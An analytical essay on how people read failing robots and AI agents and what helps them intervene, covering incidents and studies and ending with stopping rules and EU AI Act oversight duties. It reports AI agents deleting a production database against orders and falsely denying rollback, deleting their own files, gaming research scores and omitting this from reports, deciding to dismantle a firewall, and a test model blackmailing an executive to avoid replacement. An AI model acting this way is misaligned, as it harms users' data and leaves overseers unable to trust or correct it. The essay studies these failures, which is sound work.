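After the Tempe crash, investigators could compare the supervisor's account with video of what she had done. People who use software agents face a similar task when something goes wrong, because the agent also gives an account. A delivery robot stuck at a kerb usually just moves and stops, and any talk of effort comes from the people watching it. A software agent also produces text, which may contain an apology, a plea for help or a description of a struggle. The person watching then receives a human-like explanation along with the failure and doesn't have to think of one.

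Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe where such text comes from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. They then train it to write the part of a helpful assistant, much as a novelist writes a character. If a user asks an agent why it deleted a file, the model generates an answer that fits the conversation so far, including the record of its own commands. People who have made a terrible mistake often write that they panicked, so "I panicked" fits well, whatever computation selected the command. The answer may be true, because a model can draw on some of its earlier internal activity when it writes. But nothing guarantees that the answer gives the real cause, and it will sound equally sincere whether or not it does.

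An agent's earlier messages become part of the input for its next step, so a message describing the task as hopeless might make the agent's later actions fit that description. A bystander's remark that a robot looks desperate has no such effect on the robot. The order of events also matters, because an apology the agent writes after a deletion cannot have caused the deletion.

### A deleted database

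In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a program with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held live data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent also said that it had seen an empty database and assumed its command would be safe. Nobody can verify the panic from a screenshot, but an engineer can check the log to see whether the agent got an empty result just before it ran the command. If it did, she has a sequence of events to investigate, whether or not anything like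 panic was involved.

Another of the agent's statements probably mattered more. It told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because the agent had destroyed all the earlier versions, and he repeated this publicly. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin then posted that "the rollback did work" (quoted in LatestLY), although Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. His posts about the deletion and the recovery are both dated 18 July, so he may have believed the agent for only a few hours. A more trusting user could have spent those hours rebuilding the data by hand.

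The agent may therefore have delayed the repair by falsely saying that rollback was impossible, not by seeming to try. A plain error message reading "rollback not supported" could have misled Lemkin just as badly. Perhaps the confession made the false statement more convincing, since a person who has just admitted to a disaster seems to have little reason to lie about the damage. Researchers could test this by giving users the same false statement with and without the confession and counting how many still try to restore the data.

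The talk of panic more clearly affected how people told the story. SFist reported the panic as fact in its headline and added that the agent had hallucinated a cover-up, while The Register's headline said it had told "fibs galore". Lemkin complained that the agent "ignores all orders", but he also called it "a tool, with flaws like every tool".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. He does not seem to have accepted panic as the explanation, and these changes make sense whether or not the agent panicked. An instruction to stay calm would still have left the agent with access to live data.

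### Eighty-six disgraces

Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's chatbot Gemini reported that it produced streams of self-reproach while working on tasks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In the best-known case, which PC Gamer describes, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming error, then wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible and impossible universes, and repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads a product team at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

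A loop like this can sustain itself because a language model continues the text so far, and after 20 copies of a sentence, another copy may well be the most likely continuation. The 86th use of "disgrace" is therefore not evidence of deeper despair than the first.

Some users suggested that positive reinforcement might get Gemini working again, Windows Central reports. Encouraging a robot with a blocked sensor would be pointless, but a language model takes words as input, so encouragement could change what it does. Such a change wouldn't show that the user had consoled the model. A neutral sentence or a new conversation might interrupt the loop equally well. A user who tries only praise won't find out whether they would, and if the praise works, she may conclude that Gemini needed kindness.

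Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* describes a more worrying case from June. Gemini wrote that it had made so many mistakes that it could "no longer be trusted", then deleted all the code files it had created. The self-reproach came first, so it may have contributed to the deletion. An assistant who has just declared all her work worthless might plausibly throw it away, and the model may have continued the story that way. Whether or not the self-reproach contributed, it was a visible sign of failure before the damage. Unless the deletion followed within a second or two, too fast for anyone to prevent, a user who paused to laugh at the agent or feel sorry for it could have lost her chance to stop it.

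Kilpatrick's description of a looping bug is probably accurate for the repetition, but it doesn't explain why Gemini repeated an insult to itself ("I am a disgrace") rather than some other sentence, or why it deleted files in the earlier case. An engineer who treated the whole problem as a looping bug might limit how often the model can repeat a sentence without preventing it from deleting files.

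### A message in a bottle

On 9 July 2025, a month before Kilpatrick's reply, a different Gemini agent asked the public for help in a post titled *A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI*. The agent was taking part in AI Village, a project in which AI agents use their own computers to pursue goals while people watch online. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes the post, in which the agent wrote that it was stuck "not due to a lack of strategy or effort" but because its environment was broken. A bystander might say much the same about a robot in the snow, but here the agent attributed effort to itself.

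AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the people running the project responded to the agent's plea by fixing its computer and talking with it until, in their words, it felt better. This is the clearest case of an agent's wording changing what people did. It goes against the claim that anthropomorphism delays intervention, because the plea led them to intervene.

The agent's description of its struggle was less helpful as a diagnosis. The computer may have had real problems, since they found something to fix. But AI Village reports that the agent mostly clicks in the wrong places and has odd ideas about how to solve technical problems, which repairing the computer would not fix.

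In 2026 the same agent wrote a *Hostile Environment Manifesto* claiming proof of an intelligent adversary working through the system. This time the organisers asked the other agents in the village to help it, over chat and by taking over its computer on request. At one point its false belief in an adversary led it to decide to dismantle its firewall. The others talked it out of this, and after nine minutes it accepted that everything worked. Its stored memory still contained the correction a week later.

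The conversation changed the agent's behaviour, whereas reasoning with a robot at a kerb would not change the robot's. The agent stopped fighting its adversary and went back to pursuing the goals the organisers set, but it was no better at achieving them. It also began to blame its failures on bugs. "Instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug," the organisers write. Blaming a bug sounds more sensible than blaming an enemy, but either explanation would lead an engineer to inspect the computer when the problem was the agent's clicks.

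An agent can also describe its problem correctly and carry on as before. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that another language model summarised, reports that the agent posted hundreds of near-identical messages saying it would wait. In one, it recognised that it was in a loop and added, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." When people say they have been repeating themselves, they are usually about to stop. A supervisor who reads an agent's message the same way will expect the agent to recover on its own and will give it more time, but in this case the message was part of the loop.

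### A robot that could not recharge

Sometimes the accurate diagnosis comes first and the drama later. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested how well language models could control a small wheeled robot in an office. During early development, the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock malfunctioned. The model in control, Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the AI company Anthropic, kept receiving the same instruction to dock. Its replies changed a great deal, although the problem did not:

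| Reply | How the model described the problem | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| First | The docking command timed out, perhaps because the robot's sensors couldn't detect the dock | Someone may need to move the robot closer |
| Second | Docking failed again | Someone should check for obstacles and see whether the dock has power |
| Numbered 21 by the model | A "system meltdown" | Battery at 19%, not charging, docking timed out |
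| Numbered 22 | An "existential crisis" | Battery at 19% |
| Numbered 23 | A therapy session for "docking anxiety" | Battery at 19%, restart needed |
| Numbered 25 | A musical about being unable to dock | Battery at 19%, reboot needed |

Anyone who read the first two replies knew what to check. Someone who started at the twenty-second would have had to pick out the battery reading from jokes about whether a robot that docks in an empty room makes a sound. She might have replaced the model, thinking it had broken down, and left the next one with the same faulty dock.

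The wording probably didn't delay anyone at the time, because Sharrock and colleagues describe finding pages of it when they went through the model's internal text. It looks more like a series of comic sketches about a crisis than a report of one, and it includes one of HAL's lines from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each sketch became part of the input for the next, which may be why they grew more elaborate.

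The episode prompted the team to test what a model would do if it believed that its battery was low and its charger broken, and someone offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, though it may not have recognized the contents as confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The published examples don't include the same requests to a robot with a full battery, so the low battery may not have affected either response. The team could not reproduce the original outburst in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge.

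### How closely do people watch their agents?

Like viral videos of robots, these cases can't show how people usually supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides broader evidence, mainly from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed by itself, and they can interrupt it at any time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

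That interpretation is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that experience simply makes people complacent. But people who no longer approve each step have to interrupt the agent to stop mistakes they would previously have rejected, so interruptions could rise even if they were paying less attention. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. And the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people missed, or how long they took to stop the ones they saw.

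Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which is the closest equivalent to stopping a stuck robot. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Anthropic did not compare how quickly people stopped agents that apologised with how quickly they stopped those that didn't.

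Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence on missed errors. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous.

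The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of the decline may instead reflect which testers reached the fiftieth request, since those who click quickly get through more requests. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its automatic check. Even so, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that the test's design probably doesn't explain all of the misses.

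The dangerous request did not depend on the agent seeming to struggle. People can miss an agent's errors without anthropomorphizing it, just as supervisors of other machines can become complacent about automation. A message of distress might even make people more attentive by interrupting the routine of approving requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. They often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted an error, but they have to read the plan to do so.

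Neither of Anthropic's studies varied the agent's tone. Researchers could test whether apologies or expressed emotion affect how people check an agent's work by giving them the same faulty work with a plain report, an apology or an account of panic, and recording who opens the log and finds a second error. An apology could make people look harder by alerting them to a mistake, or reassure them that the agent has already found every error.

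### Calm accounts of poor results

An agent's failure may be harder to notice when its report sounds confident than when it writes in a panic, which at least draws attention to the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents, each given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, tried to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the agents' results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

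The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. The one running on Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both had raised their reported scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

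The agents were more candid in their working text than in their final reports. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's report left them out. Both reports described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a supervisor could have checked every sentence and still been misled.

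The researchers leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The answer matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but to correct the scores, the researchers only had to look at the runs and exclude the gains that came from repetition. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a related problem in another evaluation, where agents ignored explicit limits on how long to explore and how long their papers could be. Someone checking a paper's length can spot a violation immediately by counting the pages, but might miss it by asking the agent whether it followed the instructions.

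### Can "desperation" make a model cheat?

Research on the internal activity of language models makes it harder to defend ignoring everything emotional in an agent's text, which might otherwise seem the safest course. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

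The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern became stronger as the dose became more dangerous. The labels are approximate. Activity in the "desperate" pattern makes the model more likely to produce "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", so the pattern may partly represent pressure.

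Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how a model responded to programming tasks that it could not complete by legitimate means. In one, the model had to write a function that would sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and peaked as the model reasoned about using a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. Once the shortcut passed, the pattern subsided.

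This could have been only a correlation, so the researchers changed the patterns directly, a technique called steering. Strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. They also tested an early version of the model in a fictional scenario where it learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time, though the released version rarely does this. Strengthening "desperate" increased the rate, and strengthening "calm" reduced it.

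These experiments are good evidence that the patterns influence what the model does, but not that it feels anything. Researchers steer the model by changing a pattern and then measure its behaviour, which would be the same whether or not any experience accompanied the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of an emotional person and driven by such patterns, and they say that this doesn't imply subjective experience. They also found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, and that emotion may belong to a character in a story.

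The most important result for someone monitoring an agent is that the model could cheat more without sounding distressed. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and filled its output with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose by about as much, but in some cases the text stayed composed and methodical, and a supervisor who waited for signs of panic would have missed them.

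The Replit agent's claim that it panicked may therefore have been less absurd than it sounds. Some internal pattern associated with panic could have made a rash command more likely. Or no such pattern was active, and the model may have produced "panicked" afterwards because it suited an apology. The confession alone can't show which happened, because that would require a record of the model's internal activity when it issued the command.

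Anthropic argues that people who refuse to reason about models in human terms may overlook behaviour that those terms help to predict. This argument supports using words like "desperate" for a pattern that researchers can measure and change. It gives much less support to believing an agent that calls itself desperate, and Anthropic warns against taking such statements at face value. But it is a reason not to dismiss them all as a bug. A developer who found Gemini's self-reproach annoying could train the model to stop writing it. Anthropic's concern is that such training might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to conceal them. An agent trained this way might then delete its files without first writing that it could no longer be trusted.

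## What helps people see a fault as a fault and act in time?

An agent trained not to call itself a disgrace may be less distracting, but its user still has to find out what went wrong. Other remedies are meant to help people notice a failure, diagnose it, or decide when to step in. Researchers have tested some of these by checking whether people identify the fault correctly, and others mainly by collecting ratings. None of the main experiments measured how quickly people intervened, so they can't show directly whether a remedy helps people step in sooner.

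### Detecting failures from onlookers' faces

A robot often can't tell that it has failed, and a remote operator who oversees 20 robots may be looking at a different one. People nearby may reveal the failure by frowning or laughing. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program could detect failures from such reactions. They showed people 46 short clips online and recorded their faces by webcam. Forty clips showed a person or machine failing, and six showed a task going well. The dataset contains 2,452 videos of 54 people.

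The researchers trained three versions of an image-recognition program, each with a different rule for deciding which frames counted as reactions to failure. Average precision was between 90 and 96 per cent on people who appeared in the training data. On new people, two versions did no better than chance and the third scored 63.65 per cent. The program seems to have learned how particular people look when they react, which is of little use with strangers on a pavement but might help in a warehouse with the same dozen workers every day.

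Even the program's modest success with new people may not come from reading their expressions. For that version, the researchers labelled every frame of people watching six failure clips as a reaction and every frame of them watching the six successful clips as neutral. The program could therefore have picked up another difference between the clips, such as the light from the screen on viewers' faces.

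Even an accurate program for detecting people's facial reactions to robot failures would raise many false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of reactions to failure and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other faces, and one face in 100 is reacting to a failing robot. Out of 10,000 faces, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16 per cent of its alarms would be real. Operators would soon have good reason to ignore them. Waiting until several people react would reduce the false alarms but take longer.

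In a study by Bremers and colleagues, some viewers smiled at robots' failures, others looked worried, and some didn't react. When a robot shook before falling, some viewers reacted before it fell, so faces could occasionally give an early warning. The researchers also suggest that human-like robots might provoke stronger reactions, though they didn't test this. If they are right, anthropomorphism could make failures easier to detect.

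Making a noise is a simpler way to attract attention. In a field study in Sydney, Yu and colleagues added a waving flagpole to their stuck delivery robot, and later a two-note beep. The flag had little effect on how many people noticed the robot. The beep made more people look up, including some absorbed in their phones, but it didn't clearly lead more people to help. On the busiest path, people helped four times in 2.5 hours with the flag alone and six times in three hours with the flag and the beep, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

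### Showing what has gone wrong

If a robot arm grasps a cup and then stops, an onlooker may not know whether the cup is too heavy or the software has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements to make the cause clearer. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, imitating how its hand would have moved if the cup had been lighter.

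A program chooses these movements so that the hand stays still, the robot avoids collisions and the motion is preferably smooth. Within those limits, it tries to maximise |*v*||*w*|(cos *θ*)<sup>*k*</sup>, added up over the elbow, shoulder and base. Here *w* is the movement the hand would have made, *v* is the movement of the other part, and *θ* is the angle between *v* and *w*. The researchers set *k* to 3 in their user studies, so moving the elbow at 60 degrees to *w* adds only an eighth as much to the total as moving it the same distance in the direction of *w*. The robot therefore makes a large movement that points clearly towards its goal.

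The researchers showed 120 people online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failed action. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95 per cent of those who saw the new movements put the correct one first, compared with 60 per cent of the others. They also ranked the correct cause higher, at 1.98 on average compared with 3.02. People still found the cause harder to identify than the goal, partly because "the robot was not strong enough" was another reasonable answer.

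When participants then compared both kinds of movement, they thought the robot with the new movements was more like an animated character, and they wanted to help it more. Designers may therefore sometimes be able to make a robot that seems alive and that people can also diagnose. The raised elbow helped because it showed the goal and the obstacle, which a sad face would not have done.

But the robot makes this movement only after its software has determined that it can't lift the cup. A watcher may think the robot is still trying and might succeed. In the earlier model of waiting, this could raise her estimate of the chance of recovery when the true chance is close to zero. The movement could therefore improve her diagnosis and still make her wait longer. Kwon and colleagues tested diagnosis and ratings, but not time to act. Their method also can't show a fault such as a blocked sensor,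 because it applies only when something stops the robot's hand from moving.

Words can describe a wider range of faults. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked 70 non-experts to diagnose failures of a simulated robot meant to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter. Everyone diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more with either one of four kinds of explanation or none. The least detailed explanation was only that the robot could not find the object. The most detailed was that the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object because something was hiding it.

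People improved most at identifying the cause when the explanation gave both the reason for the failure and the last step the robot had completed. People given this explanation also became better at choosing a remedy than those given none. This isn't very surprising, since the fullest explanation almost states the answer. Explanations that named only the failed action helped much less, which is a more useful finding because many error messages give no other information.

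In a second study with 41 people, explanations written by a program improved diagnosis about as much as those the researchers had written by hand. But when the researchers moved the robot from a kitchen to an office, versions of the program produced the right explanation only 82 per cent of the time on average. The wrong explanations sometimes gave an object's position as the cause when the fault was in the robot's controller. Someone who believed this would move the object and leave the fault in place. An explanation in plain, mechanical language can therefore mislead people as badly as an agent's claim that it panicked. Das and colleagues measured whether people chose the right cause and remedy, but not how long they took to act.

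The Sydney robot displayed its explanation where only curious people would see it. When it stopped at a puddle with leaves in it, a pair of lenses opened on top. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the path with the puzzling area highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. People helped 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they looked through the lenses first. In 23, they told the robot it could go on, and in the others they cleared the path or pushed the robot forward. These responses were sensible, so the helpers seem to have understood the problem. But Yu and colleagues didn't test a robot without the lenses for comparison, and the message couldn't correct the impression of anyone who didn't come close enough to read it.

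The explanation also didn't stop people from anthropomorphising the robot. Three compared it to a kid and one to a little dog, even though they could read exactly what was wrong. More troublingly, some people thought their help was training the robot. One expected that it could probably solve the same problem itself next time, but hidden researchers were controlling it and it learned nothing. Someone who believed this might wait longer before helping at the next puddle.

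### Asking for help without hiding the fault

Sympathy and play could make people more willing to help a stuck robot, but they might also make it harder to see what is wrong with it. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) compared three ways for a robot to ask for help in virtual reality. The 24 participants met a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press a crossing button or push it free. The robot asked aloud, showed a sad face or projected a game onto the ground. In one game, pushing the robot made a Pac-Man figure chase ghosts in the direction the robot needed to go.

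People said they were more willing to help when the robot used a game than when it spoke. The difference was clearest when the robot needed a push. In that case, the sad face also got higher ratings than speech. But participants actually helped with 209 of the 216 requests, and the seven exceptions were spread almost evenly across the three methods. The experiment doesn't show that games or sad faces bring more help. A difference might appear on a busy street, where people have other things to do.

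Speech was much clearer than the games or the sad face. Twenty-one participants found speech straightforward, whereas 12 found the games unclear and 10 the face. Nine understood from the face that the robot needed help, but not what they should do. One thought its battery was flat, and two took a projected game for an advertisement. Games can also waste time. Eight participants complained about the extra effort, and five wanted to skip the game and help the robot.

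However, 16 participants found the spoken requests rude. This may be partly because the robot spoke like a demanding person, asking people in its way to let it pass because it was going to be late. A status message such as "Wheels stuck. Please push from behind" would name the fault and give permission to touch the robot without describing any feelings. No published trial seems to have tested whether people respond faster or more correctly to a message like this than to a sad face or a game.

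The available evidence suggests different uses for different signals:

| Signal | Main advantage | Main problem | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Can name the fault and the remedy | People must be close enough to read it | Correct diagnosis, by Das and colleagues |
| Speech | Clear instructions | Can seem rude, and traffic or headphones can drown it out | Ratings and acts of help in virtual reality |
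| Beep | Makes people look up | Some people in Sydney took it as a warning not to bump into the robot | Attention and acts of help |
| Waving flag | Needs no shared language | Some people in Sydney took it for a greeting | Attention and acts of help |
| Light | Works in a noisy street | Doesn't explain what is wrong | Help from people working with robots, but apparently no comparable trial with passers-by |

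A beep to make people look, combined with a short message explaining the problem, would probably work best. Two people in Sydney said they understood that the robot needed help only because the beep and the flag occurred together. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch, 2024) describes role-play sessions in which 17 people with relevant expertise took turns playing pedestrians and, from inside a box on wheels, stuck robots. The sessions suggested that a robot could also address a particular person and show where it needs to go. These design ideas are not evidence that people would respond sooner.

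Bystanders may be more likely to help a stuck robot if it signals its need. In a field test reported in *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, Molenaar (2026) found that 12 per cent of random bystanders were willing and able to help a robot that did so. In Sydney, people helped about once for every 450 passers-by. The two studies may have counted bystanders differently, though, and the higher figure doesn't show how many people would have helped the same robot without a signal.

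### Deciding in advance when to stop

A person who recognizes a fault can still wait too long to act. A stopping rule sets a limit before anything goes wrong, such as a number of attempts, a time without progress or an amount of money. The supervisor then doesn't have to judge in the moment whether a machine seems to be trying hard enough to deserve another chance.

Suppose a delivery company has records of 200 occasions when its robots got stuck at a kerb. Each attempt to climb it takes ten seconds:

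| Attempt | Robots still stuck beforehand | Robots freed by this attempt | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 4 | 45 | 1 | 2% |

If an operator's intervention costs 60 units and each further attempt costs ten because the robot is blocking the pavement, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above ten in 60, or about 17 per cent. The company should therefore allow two attempts, then have the robot stop its wheels and alert an operator. It should measure progress by distance gained along the route. Otherwise, a robot that seems determined because it twists and rocks might get more time than one that repeats a single movement, although neither has got closer to the pavement.

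The limit should also depend on where the robot is. If it stops on a railway line, the company should alert the railway immediately, because even a small chance of a train arriving is worse than an unnecessary call.

Software agents often have such limits. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), common toolkits for building agents let developers cap the number of turns, and one of them, LangChain, warns that removing its cap may cause infinite loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cap, typically 20 to 50 steps, along with a budget and a check for lack of progress.

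Imagine an agent repairing a program that fails 12 automatic tests. Its user sets four limits:

1. Stop if the agent uses the same tool with the same input three times in a row.
2. Stop if the number of failed tests hasn't fallen for five steps.
3. Stop after 30 steps.
4. Stop after spending $5.

By step 8, only four tests fail. The agent then tries five different changes without getting another test to pass, so the second rule stops it after step 13. At ten cents a step, it has spent $1.30. Without that rule, it would have continued to step 30 and spent $3. The first rule would not have caught the problem because the agent kept changing its approach. If the agent had reported that it was very close to a solution, that would not have affected any of the rules.

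The first rule comes from the definition of repetitive action in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which found this behaviour in 12.4 per cent of one model's test runs and 28.9 per cent of another's. Some repetition is harmless, as when an agent checks every minute whether a long job has finished. Checking for exact matches can also miss a loop in which the wording changes slightly, like the near-identical messages from the AI Village agent that kept saying it would wait.

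The same evaluation therefore also measured how similar each step of an agent's reasoning was to the next. It used Jaccard similarity, which in its simplest form is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. "I will wait for the page to load" and "I will wait for the page to respond" share seven of nine distinct words, so their similarity is 78 per cent. The evaluation's threshold was 75 per cent, so a program applying the measure to messages would flag this pair.

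None of these limits would prevent an agent from deleting a database in a single step. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, but Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Denying the agent access to live data is safer than relying on someone to read every request.

No published trial seems to have tested whether preset limits also make people intervene sooner or reduce the influence of apparent effort. The guides for software agents offer only design advice, and a supervisor might override a limit to allow one more attempt. Researchers could run the test of varied and repeated movements proposed earlier and give half the participants a fixed limit. If apparent effort delays only the participants without a limit, the limit is working. The researchers would also need to count how often the limit stops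 a robot that was about to recover.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must enable their overseers to detect malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

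Article 14 doesn't mention anthropomorphism or specify how quickly anyone must intervene. A supervisor who gives a robot more time because it seems to be trying isn't obviously relying on its output, so a warning about automation bias may not help her. Its requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations may be more useful. A manufacturer could meet part of this requirement by explaining that a robot's repeated attempts don't mean it is likely to recover. But Article 14 covers only people assigned to oversee a system, so it doesn't help bystanders.

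Making supervisors aware of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it is used contribute to the bias. Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias. One practical test would be to plant faults in a realistic exercise and record how many supervisors stop the system and how quickly.

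These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope (2026) reports that the new date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028.

Robots may come under different rules. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that the amendment means the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements, including human oversight, that apply from 2 August 2028 to the EU's Machinery Regulation. They will cover a machine only if its AI is relevant to safety and the law already requires an outside body to assess it, with some exceptions for manufacturers that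 follow agreed standards. The department expects relatively few machines to meet these conditions at present, so many of the robots people see stuck on pavements may fall outside the rules.
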